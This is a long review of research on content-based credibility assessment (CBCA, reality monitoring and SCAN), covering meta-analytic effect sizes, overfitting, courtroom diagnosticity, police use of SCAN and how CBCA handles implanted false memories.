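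The results for adults are weaker. Amado, Arce and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) reality criteria in adults*, pooled 39 studies and found an average effect of about d = 0.25 per criterion. Self-deprecation and pardoning the accused did not separate true from invented accounts. The results also varied so much that the team could not expect the other criteria to work in most new samples. The criteria worked better in field studies of sexual offences and partner violence.

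In 2016, Oberlader's team pooled studies of both CBCA and reality monitoring (RM), combining results that included raters' verdicts, total scores and classifications by statistical models. After a correction in 2019, the team reported d = 1.01 across 55 studies. *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* converts the original result, which was almost the same, into a hit rate of nearly 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%. About 92% of the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so 1.01 is a poor guide to what any particular study will find.

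Publication bias could have inflated all these figures. If researchers publish mainly studies that found an effect, pooling them can produce a convincing result even when no effect exists. Amado and colleagues noticed similar selection within studies, where some researchers had left out the results for criteria that failed to separate the groups.

In *Validity Of Content-Based Techniques For Credibility Assessment* (2021), Oberlader's team extended their earlier analysis to 71 studies. They tried several methods of correcting for bias, but only one performed well under conditions they had set in advance. With that method, Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) and Reality Monitoring (RM) still distinguished true from invented statements. The studies differed too much for a precise estimate, so the team could say only that the effect was moderate to large.

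Most recently, *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (Sporer, Hauch and colleagues, 2025) pooled only field studies with strict standards for establishing which statements were true. Single criteria had much larger effects than most cues to deception, and they worked about equally well for abuse allegations and other events. However, the effects changed with the proportion of true statements in a sample. The difference between the average scores of true and false statements should not depend on how many of each there are, so the way researchers selected their cases probably influenced the results.

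### Why a total does better than its parts

Suppose each of n criteria separates true from invented accounts by d, and any two criteria have a correlation of r within each group. Measured in standard deviations of a single criterion, the totals of the two groups differ by nd. The total itself has a standard deviation of √(n(1 + (n − 1)r)), so its effect size is:

d(total) = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

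If nineteen criteria each had an effect size of d = 0.25 and were uncorrelated, the effect size of their total score would be 1.09. But real criteria are correlated. The average correlation in a study of Scottish officer trainees was 0.13, which would reduce the total's effect size to 0.60. At that correlation, it could not exceed 0.25/√0.13 = 0.69, however many similar criteria were added. Adding criteria therefore helps little unless they measure something different.

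The formula roughly fits the Scottish results. The average effect for a single criterion was g = 0.28, from which the formula predicts an effect of about 0.65 for a total score on seventeen criteria. The actual effect was 0.78.

Some criteria also look weak because they appear in almost every account, like logical structure, or in almost none, like misunderstood details. These criteria barely affect the difference between group averages.

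Disagreement between coders further reduces the criteria's accuracy. In the adult studies, the average reliability of a single criterion was 0.61. Random coding errors multiply the effect size by the square root of the reliability, so an observed d of 0.25 would be 0.25/√0.61 = 0.32 with perfect coding.

Amado and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.97 for the total score, using a formula that treats the nineteen criteria as repeated measurements of one thing. That estimate is too high. If the criteria were unrelated, the total would be no more reliable than a typical criterion. In a study from Geneva, the agreement between raters' totals was 0.76.

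A simple total also gives every criterion the same weight. *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* argues that this may hide the value of the best criteria, and cites a study by Hommers that identified children whose invented accounts had higher totals than their true ones. One remedy is to set the weights with a statistical model. Oberlader and colleagues found that such models separated true statements from invented ones better than simple totals did, but part of that advantage may not be real.

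### Childbirth, a night exercise and overfitting

Wolf and Steller (1997) compared 15 Berlin women who described giving birth with 15 who had not given birth and made up an account. They chose childbirth because, like sexual abuse, it is personal, painful and partly beyond the person's control. The women who made up accounts received brochures from gynaecological practices and had a week to prepare. A statistical model using 18 criteria classified all 30 accounts correctly.

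This 100% is meaningless. The model, a discriminant analysis, sets a weight for each criterion so that the weighted total separates the two groups as well as possible. With 18 weights to adjust and only 30 accounts, it can fit chance differences between the groups. If a few of the real mothers happened to criticise themselves, self-criticism can get a high weight even if mothers in general don't criticise themselves. If the researchers had replaced each account's 18 scores with random numbers, some set of weights would still have separated the two groups perfectly about nine times in ten.

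Overfitting means fitting a model to chance patterns in one sample. The model then looks accurate on that sample but is less accurate on new cases.

Oberlader's team entered the 100% result in their meta-analysis as an effect of g = 3.66, the largest in the analysis. They issued the 2019 correction because they had mistakenly entered one study twice, the diploma thesis based on this same experiment.

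The criteria differed between the real and invented births, with an average effect of 1.22 or 0.85 depending on the calculation. However, the real mothers spoke for 40 minutes on average and those who invented a birth for 22, which gave the raters more to count in the real accounts. A second childbirth study, in Bremen, found a larger average effect of 1.93 with 20 real and 20 invented accounts. Childbirth is probably an easy test for CBCA because it is long, complicated and hard to describe from general knowledge.

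Sporer's study of 72 trainees in Scotland was a harder test of the criteria. Half had been on a weekend with an overnight military exercise, and the other half pretended they had. All of them knew about army life, and the interviewer asked everyone about the same four activities, including camouflage and patrolling. Only four criteria reliably separated the two groups.

A model using seventeen criteria classified 81.9% of these accounts correctly. Sporer then cross-validated the model, classifying each trainee's account with weights chosen from the other 71 trainees' accounts. Accuracy fell to 72.2%. When Sporer dropped two criteria that did not fit with the rest, accuracy without cross-validation stayed at 81.9%, but cross-validated accuracy rose to 73.6%.

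Cross-validation still tests the model on people from the same training corps who described the same exercise to the same kind of interviewer, so it does not show how well those weights would work on a robbery victim's statement.

Niehaus (2001) studied German children aged 4 to 12. Forty had been in a traffic accident, which hospital records and parents confirmed, and forty similar children invented one. The average effect size per criterion was 0.68, although the real accounts were again more than twice as long.

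Niehaus also asked children to retell another child's accident, which brought the number of accounts not based on experience to 120. A model separated these from the 40 real ones with 90% accuracy, or 82% after cross-validation. That 82% is a modest improvement on the 75% accuracy of calling every account false. A small Austrian follow-up with ten real accounts found an average effect size of only 0.32, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

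### What a verdict says about one statement

A court needs to know how much an expert's opinion should change its view of one witness. The diagnosticity ratio measures this. For a verdict of "credible", it is:

share of true statements judged credible / share of false statements judged credible

The court multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the verdict is uninformative, because experts accept true and false statements equally often.

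Welle (2016), in *A call to improve the validity of criterion-based content analysis (CBCA)*, reports on 60 statements that children and teenagers gave to the Geneva police. Medical findings, witnesses, confessions and other evidence confirmed 40 of the allegations, and the other 20 remained unconfirmed. Three experienced raters scored each statement on the nineteen criteria and then judged whether it was credible.

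One rater accepted 90% of the confirmed statements and 50% of the unconfirmed ones. If we treat the unconfirmed statements as false, this rater was 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 times as likely to accept a true statement as a false one. If a judge initially thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, the odds are 1 to 1. After this rater calls it credible, the odds are 1.8 to 1, and the probability that it is true is 1.8/2.8, or about 64%. If the judge had started at 80%, the probability would rise to 88%.

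The same rater's verdict of "not credible" would be more informative. The rater rejected 10% of the confirmed statements and 50% of the unconfirmed ones, so a rejection would cut the odds to a fifth and lower a probability of 50% to 17%. A rejection by either of the other two raters would lower it to about 27%. This is a problem for CBCA because its developers insist that a lack of criteria does not indicate a lie. However, the figures come from few cases, and the first rater rejected only four confirmed statements.

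Treating every unconfirmed statement as false also makes the rater look less accurate. Suppose six of the twenty were true and the rater accepted true statements at the usual rate of 90%. The rater would then have accepted about 33% of the false ones, and so accepted true statements 2.7 times as often as false ones. A "credible" verdict would raise the probability that a statement is true from 50% to 73%.

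A court must also avoid counting evidence twice, for instance when the same medical report has influenced both the judge's 50% and the expert's verdict. Criteria within a statement can also be counted twice. Two criteria that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 would together multiply the odds by 4 if they were independent, but only by 2 if they always appeared together.

### Raters who believe too much

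The table shows how often raters in these studies accepted true and false accounts. For Geneva, it counts unconfirmed statements as false.

| Study and rater | True accounts accepted | False accounts accepted | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, first rater | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Geneva, second rater | 85% | 60% | 1.4 |
| Geneva, third rater | 80% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Military exercise, CBCA rater | 92% | 72% | 1.3 |
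| Military exercise, untrained raters | 75% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Traffic accidents, trained raters | 68% | 23% | 3.0 |
| Traffic accidents, untrained raters | 68% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Childbirth in Berlin, one rater | 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Childbirth in Berlin, another rater | 93% | 7% | 14 |

The ratio of 14 rests on a single invented birth that the rater accepted. One more mistake of that kind would have halved it.

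The military exercise gives the clearest example of truth bias, because Sporer knew who had been there. A rater briefly trained in CBCA believed more of the true accounts than untrained readers did, but also more of the lies, and the ratio of the two was the same. The training made the rater more inclined to believe people but no better at telling who had been on the exercise.

One reason may be that all nineteen criteria are cues to truth, as Vrij and colleagues explain. A rater who finds an odd detail has a reason to believe the speaker, but no criterion gives a reason to doubt them. Even a liar's account usually meets a few of the criteria.

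More thorough training may help. Niehaus gave raters intensive practice and tested their knowledge. The trained raters accepted far fewer invented accidents as true than untrained raters did, and recognised the same share of real ones. But each group had only two raters, so some of the difference could come from individual ability.

Another remedy is to add criteria that indicate lying. Welle calls the Geneva results "less convincing" than earlier ones and asks for new criteria to improve judgments of both confirmed and unconfirmed accounts. Criteria for lying could help by giving raters a reason to doubt an account and by measuring something other than richness of detail.

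The proposed signs of lying have a mixed record so far. In Bender's perjury study, four signs appeared more often in the false testimony, with effect sizes from −0.41 to −1.52, though Bender may have known which statements were false. Niehaus tested four signs and found that two distinguished false statements from true ones. In the Austrian follow-up, two of these signs never appeared and the other two showed no reliable difference.

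Amado and colleagues found more repetition in adults' invented accounts than in true ones, but no reliable difference in clichés. Repetition would be a risky criterion in court, since a witness may repeat things simply because several interviewers have asked about them.

### Is this accurate enough for a court?

Courts in Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain accept opinions that use these criteria. Amado and colleagues assessed CBCA against the US Supreme Court's standards for scientific evidence, set in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). A court applying these standards considers whether a method can be and has been tested, whether its error rate is known, whether the research has passed peer review and whether the relevant scientists generally accept the method.

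Amado and colleagues think that CBCA meets the first four standards and that its acceptance among scientists is unclear. But a known error rate can still be high, and their figure of about 10% for real cases depends on the doubtful field studies.

They also argue that a court should never accept a false accusation because of such a test, so the false positive rate should be zero. They consider this achievable because, in field studies, about 97% of true statements "contained more reality criteria than fabricated accounts". But the 97% is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It does not imply that there is a cut-off score that 97% of true statements reach and no false statement does.

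If scores follow normal distributions, no cut-off can exclude every false statement. A cut-off that let through only 1% of them would be 2.33 standard deviations above their average score, and it would also reject many true statements. With an effect of 2.71, Φ(2.71 − 2.33) = 65% of true statements would pass. With the audited field effect of 1.08, only Φ(1.08 − 2.33) = 11% would.

Defenders can reply that experts judge each statement against the witness's own abilities instead of using a cut-off. Most studies ignore differences between speakers, so they may underestimate a careful expert's accuracy. That is plausible, but these meta-analyses cannot confirm it because they measured how well the content criteria work, not how accurate the full procedure is. *Análisis de la validez de las declaraciones* (2015) warns against carrying out only part of that procedure and against applying CBCA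 too widely.

*A true denial or a false confession?* tested statement analysis on suspects and argues that, with an error rate of about 30%, evaluators cannot present their assessments as beyond reasonable doubt, so criminal courts should not accept them as scientific evidence on suspects' accounts. That standard is too strict for a single piece of evidence, because it applies to the case as a whole. A court can still learn something from a weak test if it knows how often the test is wrong.

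Courts seem to follow these opinions closely. Amado and colleagues cite an analysis of Spanish judgments in which courts convicted in 93.3% of cases where a psychologist's report had confirmed the testimony, and acquitted in every case where it had not. Other evidence may have supported the same verdict in many of these cases. But if the judges relied mainly on the reports, they gave them far more weight than a diagnosticity ratio of 1.8 justifies.

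## What is Scientific Content Analysis, and does it work?

Police use Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) to decide whom to suspect. Lawyers can question the nineteen criteria when an expert brings them to court, but they seldom get to question SCAN, because police use it earlier. Avinoam Sapir, a former polygraph examiner with the Israeli police, based SCAN on his experience of testing suspects. He has taught it since the 1980s and sells it through his company in Phoenix, Arizona, the Laboratory for Scientific Interrogation.

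ProPublica's 2019 investigation *Why are cops around the world using this outlandish mindreading tool* describes a typical use of SCAN. After a woman disappeared in Elkhart, Indiana, in 1992, the police had two suspects fill in a questionnaire about that day. A detective trained in SCAN judged one man truthful and the other, Ricky Joyner, deceptive. Joyner had written "went home" instead of "I went home" and "a girlfriend" instead of "my girlfriend", and his handwriting grew larger in the last two lines. A court later convicted Joyner of murdering the woman.

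The conviction doesn't show that the detective read the statement correctly, especially since ProPublica has questioned some of the trial evidence. Joyner also misspelled several words and left out "I" throughout his account of the day, so the missing pronouns may reflect only how he wrote.

### Marking up a statement

The subject writes down by hand everything that happened in a given period. No investigator is present, and the subject is told not to cross anything out. The analyst then circles the pronouns and marks other features in colour, such as pink for missing time and yellow for details that seem unimportant. Sapir prefers analysts to know nothing else about the case. This is a sensible precaution that statement validity assessment (SVA) lacks, because its experts begin with the case file.

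Suppose that a café's takings disappear from the safe overnight and the manager writes ten lines:

> I started at four and the café was busy until eight.
> My colleague Tom went home at half past eight.
> I counted the takings and put the money in the safe.
> Wiped the counter.
> Later on I locked up and walked home.
> I rang my sister at ten [crossed out] half past ten.
> I don't remember if I locked the safe.
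> In the morning I opened the safe.
> The cash was gone.
> I rang the owner and felt sick.

SCAN has no fixed list of criteria, but researchers usually test the twelve described in Vrij's *Detecting Lies and Deceit* (2008). The table applies them to the manager's statement. Its last column shows how an analyst using criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) would treat each feature.

| SCAN criterion | In the manager's statement | Under SCAN | Under CBCA |
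|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of allegations | He never writes "I did not take the money" | Deception | Not used |
| Social introduction | Tom has a name and a role, but the sister and the owner have no names | Truth for Tom, deception for the others | Not used |
| Spontaneous corrections | The crossed-out "ten" | Deception | Truth |
| Lack of conviction or memory | He can't remember locking the safe | Deception | Truth |
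| Structure | 20% of the text before the event, 50% on it and 30% after it would suggest truth | Depends on what the event is | Not used |
| Emotions | "Felt sick", after the climax of the story | Truth | Truth |
| Objective and subjective time | One line for four hours of work and one for wiping a counter | Deception | Not used |
| Out of sequence and extraneous information | The safe comes up after the phone call, and the counter is irrelevant | Deception | Truth |
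| Missing information | "Later on" skips some time | Deception | Not used |
| First person singular, past tense | Most of the lines | Truth | Not used |
| Pronouns | "Wiped the counter" has no "I" | Deception | Not used |
| Change in language | "The takings" and "the money" become "the cash" | Deception, unless events justify the change | Not used |

Most of these features count against the manager, but an honest man could have written every line. If he didn't know that anyone suspected him, he had no reason to deny the theft.

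The change from "the money" to "the cash" shows how much depends on the analyst. Sapir teaches that a new word means something has changed in the writer's mind. If the analyst can find a reason for the new word in the events described, the writer may be truthful. One analyst might reason that the manager thinks of the money differently once it is missing and accept the change, while another might see no reason for it and suspect him.

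The structure criterion is just as flexible. If the analyst treats the event as the closing of the café, from counting the takings to the end of the evening, the ten lines divide into 20%, 50% and 30%, the pattern Sapir expects of a truthful statement. If the analyst treats the event as the discovery of the empty safe, the lines divide into 70%, 20% and 10%, which suggests deception.

Sapir sometimes gives a numerical rule without evidence. In his analysis of a memoir by James Comey, a former FBI director, he counted "left" twenty times and "departed" once, and called the scene with "departed" "quite likely to be deceptive". He says in a footnote that a ratio of three to one makes deception likely and four to one makes it definite. Applying this rule would label any writer who favours one word and once uses a synonym as probably lying.

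### Why the two methods disagree

Like SCAN, Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) grew out of casework, but researchers later gave it a fixed list of criteria, a scoring scale and some theory. SCAN has no standard scale and no published explanation of why its features should distinguish liars from honest people. Unlike reality monitoring (RM), it doesn't draw on memory research. A SCAN analyst writes a report and reaches a conclusion, but readers can't tell how much weight the analyst gave each feature.

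Vrij suggests that the opposite readings come from different ideas about what liars do. CBCA assumes that a liar wants to convince someone that an invented event took place, and so avoids sounding unsure. Sapir seems to assume that a liar mainly wants to hide something. Such a liar might write that they watched television but can't remember what was on.

Both kinds of liar exist, so who is right depends partly on which kind the analyst is facing. But Vrij reports that the evidence doesn't favour Sapir. In many studies, corrections, memory gaps and disordered or irrelevant details were equally common in true and false statements. When studies did find a difference, these features were more common in true statements. The research isn't a perfect test of SCAN's version, because most of it concerned speech, and a SCAN subject who crosses out a word is also breaking an instruction.

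### High scores from uncertain cases

The most favourable results come from two studies of real cases. Lawrence Driscoll published the first in 1994, using 30 statements that suspects had written just before a polygraph test. The SCAN verdict was "truthful" for 8 of the 11 supposedly truthful statements and "deceptive" for 18 of the 19 supposedly deceptive ones. But nobody had independently established which suspects were telling the truth, so we can't tell from these figures how accurate SCAN was.

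Smith (2001) gave 27 statements to five groups of assessors in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study for the British Home Office. Three groups, with different levels of experience in SCAN, used the technique. The other two groups, experienced detectives and new recruits, relied on their own judgement. The SCAN users recognised at least 80% of the truths and 75% of the lies, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the experienced detectives.

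In this study, police had sorted the statements using confessions and other evidence. *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) explains how this method can hide SCAN's mistakes. If police wrongly believe a suspect because of a SCAN analysis, they may stop investigating and never find the evidence that would expose the lie, so the case never enters the sample as an error.

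Vrij (2015), in *Deception Detection*, notes that Armistead disputes Smith's conclusion that SCAN users did no better than the detectives. With only 27 statements, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the groups were equally good. But Smith's study gives no reason to pay for the training either.

### When researchers know who lied

Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher tested SCAN more fairly in *Does the truth come out in the writing?* (2012). They asked 61 people to write about what they had just done. One group had done nothing wrong and told the truth. The others had stolen an exam paper on the researchers' instructions. Some of them lied about everything they had done, while the rest hid only the theft and were truthful about their other activities. If SCAN works by exposing what people leave out, it should have identified the people who hid the theft.

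SCAN did not separate honest writers from either group of liars, but RM separated them from both. Snook (2013), in *Science BEAT*, a column in a Canadian police magazine, reports that SCAN was about 50% to 60% accurate, compared with about 71% for RM. He adds that the six coders reached 80% agreement on only about half of the criteria, which limits how much anyone can conclude from the result.

In a study with more statements, Bogaard and colleagues asked 117 students in Maastricht to write about one unpleasant event from the past few months and to invent another. Four raters, who did not know which stories were true, scored all 234 on each criterion, using a three-point scale. The average total score was 5.33 for true stories and 5.15 for invented ones, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

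The table shows how often some of the criteria appeared.

| Criterion | Sapir expects it more often in | True stories | Invented stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in language | Invented stories | 12.0% | 24.8% |
| Social introduction | True stories | 76.9% | 87.2% |
| Structure | True stories | 67.5% | 56.4% |
| Spontaneous corrections | Invented stories | 56.4% | 58.1% |
| Lack of conviction or memory | Invented stories | 18.8% | 16.4% |
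| Out of sequence and extraneous information | Invented stories | 21.4% | 22.2% |

Only the difference in changes of language was statistically significant. Clear introductions of other people were, if anything, more common in the invented stories, the opposite of what Sapir teaches. SCAN and CBCA can't both be right about corrections and memory gaps. Bogaard and colleagues favour CBCA's interpretation because it has more research behind it and CBCA detects lies better than chance. But both interpretations can be wrong, and neither feature helped distinguish the true stories from the invented ones in this study.

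Change in language may deserve more research. It appeared in 29 invented stories and 14 true ones, so about a third of the stories with this supposed sign of lying were true. The raters counted every change, because Sapir's manual doesn't explain which changes are justified. An analyst who ignored changes that seemed justified might be better or worse at telling true stories from invented ones.

A statistical model that combined the criteria classified 59% of the true stories and 65% of the invented ones correctly. After cross-validation, those figures fell to 53% and 49.6%, which is no better than chance. Total scores on CBCA and RM did distinguish true from invented stories in the part of the sample where researchers tried them, so the two kinds of story differed in detectable ways. Nobody had accused the students of anything, so the experiment could not test direct denials, which had been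 the best single criterion in Driscoll's study.

### Would better training or clearer rules help?

In *SCAN as an investigative tool* (2016), Miet Vanderhallen and two colleagues tested how well people with different levels of experience judged four statements about traffic accidents. Police officers trained in SCAN were right 68% of the time, compared with 72% for officers who didn't use SCAN and 65% for students. The trained officers showed no sign of an advantage, but with only four statements, one that was unusually easy or hard could shift a whole group's average.

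In a second study, the same team found that raters rarely agreed on which criteria were present. Bogaard's team found the same problem in 82 sexual abuse cases in which the Dutch police had used SCAN (*SCAN is largely driven by 12 criteria*, 2014). Twelve criteria accounted for most of the analysis, but the study's two coders agreed poorly on most of them.

Clearer rules can fix the disagreement between raters. In the Maastricht experiment, three of the raters had only two hours of training, but they used a fixed list and a scale. Their average kappa with the fourth rater was almost 0.8. The criteria still didn't distinguish true stories from invented ones, so poor agreement can't be SCAN's only problem.

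Police who trust SCAN often dismiss these experiments because a student inventing a story is under much less pressure than a suspect, which is a fair criticism of most laboratory research on lying. But Sapir has also applied SCAN to Comey's memoir, a government report and the Book of Genesis, so his supporters can't easily argue that student essays are the wrong kind of text.

### Why police still use it

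In 2016, a group run by the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Defense to study interrogation reviewed the evidence and reported that agencies widely used SCAN "in spite of a lack of supporting research". The group named the FBI, the CIA and US Army intelligence as users. In 2018, the FBI paid Sapir's company at least $1,800 for training. When ProPublica investigated in 2019, the company listed 417 American agencies it had trained. The Texas Rangers sent 26 people to its training in December 2017.

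The courses have also run outside the United States. Bogaard, Verschuere and Meijer (2021), in *Centre for Policing and Security*, called on a Belgian policing centre to stop offering a yearly SCAN course. They had asked 55 researchers who publish on verbal lie detection for their opinion, and 88% of the 25 who replied called SCAN pseudoscience. Researchers who dislike SCAN may have been more likely to reply, so the percentage could be too high. Bogaard, Verschuere and Meijer give a more persuasive reason for using the word. They argue that a method that fails a test can still be scientific, but only if its supporters then revise their claims, which SCAN's supporters have not done.

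*SCANning for truth* (Goormans, Mergaerts and Vandeviver, 2024) examines how scholars and practitioners see SCAN's usefulness. It likewise describes SCAN as a method that agencies around the world learn, although researchers dispute its validity.

Part of its appeal is the promise of quick answers for little work. Sapir says on his website that police can fax a questionnaire to a hundred people and solve the case within an hour of getting the replies. The method also suits officers who already think they can spot a liar. Schell-Leugers, Vanderhallen and colleagues (2026), in *A European-wide survey of police officers’ beliefs and perceptions on suspect interviews*, questioned investigators in six countries and found that those in every country except Norway overestimated their ability to detect lies. In earlier American surveys, officers estimated their own accuracy at 74% to 77%, far above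 the 54% that people typically achieve.

Using SCAN on the job doesn't necessarily teach officers whether it works. Sapir's company argues that physical evidence and confessions confirm SCAN's results every day. But officers are likely to remember the cases it seemed to solve, and they may never learn about the liars it led them to believe. A confession is also weak confirmation if the interrogator was already convinced of the suspect's guilt. One Indiana police captain, who had used SCAN for almost twenty years, called it "a faith-based system" and told reporters that he couldn't explain how it worked, though he thought it was usually right.

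Courts rarely get the chance to challenge faith in Scientific Content Analysis. In an unusual 1997 case in North Carolina, a social worker testified against a foster mother accused of child abuse, saying that the woman's remark about brushing her teeth was a sign of deception and that calling the child "the baby" indicated abuse. The trial ended in an acquittal.

### Can it help interviewers ask better questions?

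Some users defend SCAN as a way to prepare for interviews rather than to detect lies. In the café case, an analyst who marks "later on" might suggest asking, "What happened between wiping the counter and locking up?" This is a good question whether or not the manager is lying. Vrij likes this use of SCAN, and also the idea of looking for changes within a statement, since it compares writers with themselves. Smith also thought SCAN could be useful early in an investigation.

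The defence works only if interviewers keep an open mind. If the analyst has already told them that the manager is deceptive, they may press him to confess instead of asking what happened, which increases the risk of a false confession. Vrij suspects that many investigators do use SCAN to decide who is lying, and the training encourages them to. On its page *Basic and Advanced SCAN*, the Michigan State Police promises that the basic course will show officers "whether the subject is truthful or deceptive" and whether the person was involved in the crime.

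The experiments on lie detection can't show whether SCAN improves interviews, because a feature unrelated to honesty could still point to a gap worth asking about. The poor agreement between analysts is a smaller problem here. Two analysts may direct an interviewer to different passages, but a pointless question usually does less harm than a false accusation.

Researchers could test the defence by giving interviewers the same statements with passages marked by a SCAN analyst, by an experienced detective without SCAN training, or at random. They could then count how many new, confirmable facts each set of interviews produced. If the SCAN markings did no better than the detective's, police could get the same benefit by asking for a written account and reading it carefully.

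## Can content criteria tell a false memory from a lie?

An interviewer who keeps returning to a gap in someone's account may obtain a new fact, but may also help to create a memory of something that never happened. The speaker is then wrong without lying. Accuracy and sincerity are separate, so there are four possibilities:

| | The speaker is sincere | The speaker means to deceive |
|---|---|---|
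| The account is accurate | True memory: a passenger describes a breakdown they sat through | A lie that happens to be true: an employee who overslept invents a breakdown, unaware that the bus really did break down |
| The account is inaccurate | False memory: a passenger sincerely remembers a breakdown that never happened | Ordinary lie: an employee who overslept invents a breakdown on a day when every bus ran |

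Researchers developed and tested the content criteria by comparing true memories with ordinary lies. Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009) note in *Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events* that almost all studies of criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) had made only this comparison. Reality monitoring (RM), which treats lies as reports of imagined events, has the same limitation.

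An ordinary lie differs from a true memory in two ways: the event didn't happen, and the speaker is trying to deceive. If lies score lower on content criteria, either difference could be the reason. False memories help separate the two, because the event didn't happen but the speaker is sincere.

### Planting a childhood memory

In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell asked the relatives of 24 people for three real events from each person's childhood. They added an invented one, in which the person got lost in a shopping mall. After a written questionnaire and two interviews, six people (25%) reported at least a partial memory of being lost. Critics objected that the sample was small and that the researchers had not defined a partial memory.

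*Lost in the Mall Again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 123 people in Ireland, after excluding 63 others who, according to relatives, might really have been lost. The interviewers encouraged participants to keep trying to remember and to imagine what they couldn't recall. The share with a false memory rose from 15% in the questionnaire to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. Most of these memories were partial, and only 8% of participants had a full one.

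One participant remembered nothing the week before the second interview. In that interview, they described running down the stairs of a shopping centre into a clothes shop and meeting a kind old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. They found it odd to remember the skirt, and they couldn't recall being reunited with their mother. An analyst using CBCA could credit this account for its setting, the admitted memory gap and perhaps the skirt as a superfluous detail.

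Published estimates of how often young adults form such memories range from 0% to 65%, partly because researchers define them differently. *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) therefore applied a single coding scheme to the transcripts of 423 people. To count as a false memory, an account had to show that the person largely accepted that the event had happened, pictured some of it and added details that the researchers had not supplied. About 30% of the accounts met this standard. In another 23%, people accepted the event to some degree but didn't seem to remember it.

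The rate rose to 46% when the suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise but no photograph of the event. The 0% came from a study in which a sibling suggested an implausible event, an enema. Critics also doubt that a memory of getting lost is comparable to a memory of abuse. Researchers can't ethically plant a memory of abuse to find out, so although these rates show what suggestion can do, they don't measure how many accusations result from it.

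### A memory or only a belief?

Shaw and Porter (2015) reported a much higher rate in *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*. They interviewed 60 Canadian students three times, about a week apart, and told half of them that they had committed a theft or an assault in early adolescence and that the police had been involved. The interviewer falsely said that the students' parents had reported this, and mentioned a real friend who had supposedly been there. She told students who remembered nothing that most people can recover lost memories if they try hard enough, and asked them to visualise the event every night.

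Shaw and Porter classified 70% of the students accused of a crime as having a false memory of it. To meet their definition, a student had to, among other things, give at least ten details and say afterwards that they had believed the event happened.

Three other memory researchers argued in 2018 that this definition mixed memories with beliefs. Their judges recoded the same transcripts and also found false memories in 70% of the students when they used Shaw and Porter's rules. With Scoboria's scheme, they found false memories in only 26%, while another 43% merely accepted the event. With an older scheme, they found false memories in 30%. Laypeople who read some of the transcripts were fairly confident that a student was remembering when the older scheme also classed the account as a memory, but not when it didn't.

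The critics have the better argument, because ten details are weak evidence of remembering when someone has spent two weeks picturing the event on request. Shaw has replied that people are the best judges of their own memories, but a person can believe that something happened without remembering it. In the Irish study, 14% of people said they remembered being lost, a lower rate than the researchers' coding gave, while 52% said they believed it had happened but didn't remember it. Even by the lower estimates, eight or nine of Shaw and Porter's 30 students came to remember a crime they had not committed.

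The distinction matters for content analysis because someone who only believes that an event happened may have little to say about it. But researchers recognise a false memory partly by its detail and coherence, which are also signs of truth under CBCA, so the accounts they select as "full" false memories are likely to score well. Courts may see a similar selection, since police and prosecutors have more reason to pursue a detailed accusation than a vague one.

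### True, suggested and invented accounts

Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues tested CBCA on false memories in two experiments. The first used transcripts from an earlier study in which researchers told 45 students that they had once put Slime, a brightly coloured toy gel, in a teacher's desk and been punished for it. Of the 45, 21 developed a full memory and seven had images of the event without seeming to remember it. Blandón-Gitlin's team compared these 28 students' accounts of the Slime event with their accounts of a real event at school.

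Two judges with experience of CBCA in real cases scored the transcripts without knowing which accounts were true. They used sixteen of the criteria, for a maximum of 32 points. True accounts averaged 13.06 and suggested ones 10.33, a statistically significant difference.

That comparison overstates how well the criteria worked for most students, because it gives the seven students with only images as much weight as the 21 with full memories. If every student counts equally, the difference shrinks from 2.7 points to about 1.8. Among students with full memories, the difference was only 0.8 points and not statistically significant.

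The real event was also more recent than the supposed prank, which may have made it easier to describe. Every suggested account was about Slime, so the judges might have guessed that the Slime event was false.

The second experiment avoided both problems and added invented accounts. In Los Angeles, 76 students each spent 15 seconds on a series of odd tasks. A week later, an interviewer asked them to describe three unusual tasks, such as sticking pins in a small scarecrow. Each student had done only one of the three. The interviewer falsely said that a video showed the student doing a second, and asked the student to pretend to have done the third. A judge decided that 51 students had formed a full or partial memory of the suggested task, and the two CBCA judges scored these students' accounts.

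| Group | True accounts | Suggested accounts | Invented accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood event, images only (7 students) | 12.5 | 7.9 | – |
| Childhood event, full memory (21) | 13.6 | 12.8 | – |
| Recent task, partial memory (32) | 12.0 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Recent task, full memory (19) | about 10.3 | about 9.6 | about 10.2 |

The last row was calculated from the published averages for the other 32 students and for all 51. Across all 51 students, true accounts again scored higher than suggested ones (11.39 against 9.58), but the difference was not significant among those with full memories.

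Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues suggest that people with full false memories had drawn more detail from related real events. That fits the childhood experiment, where the suggested accounts of students with full memories scored nearly five points higher than those of students with only images, but not the second experiment, where suggested accounts scored about the same in both groups. The gap between true and suggested accounts narrowed there because students with full false memories gave poorer accounts of the task they had really done. Perhaps they were easier to mislead because they remembered the session less well, but 19 students are too few to tell.

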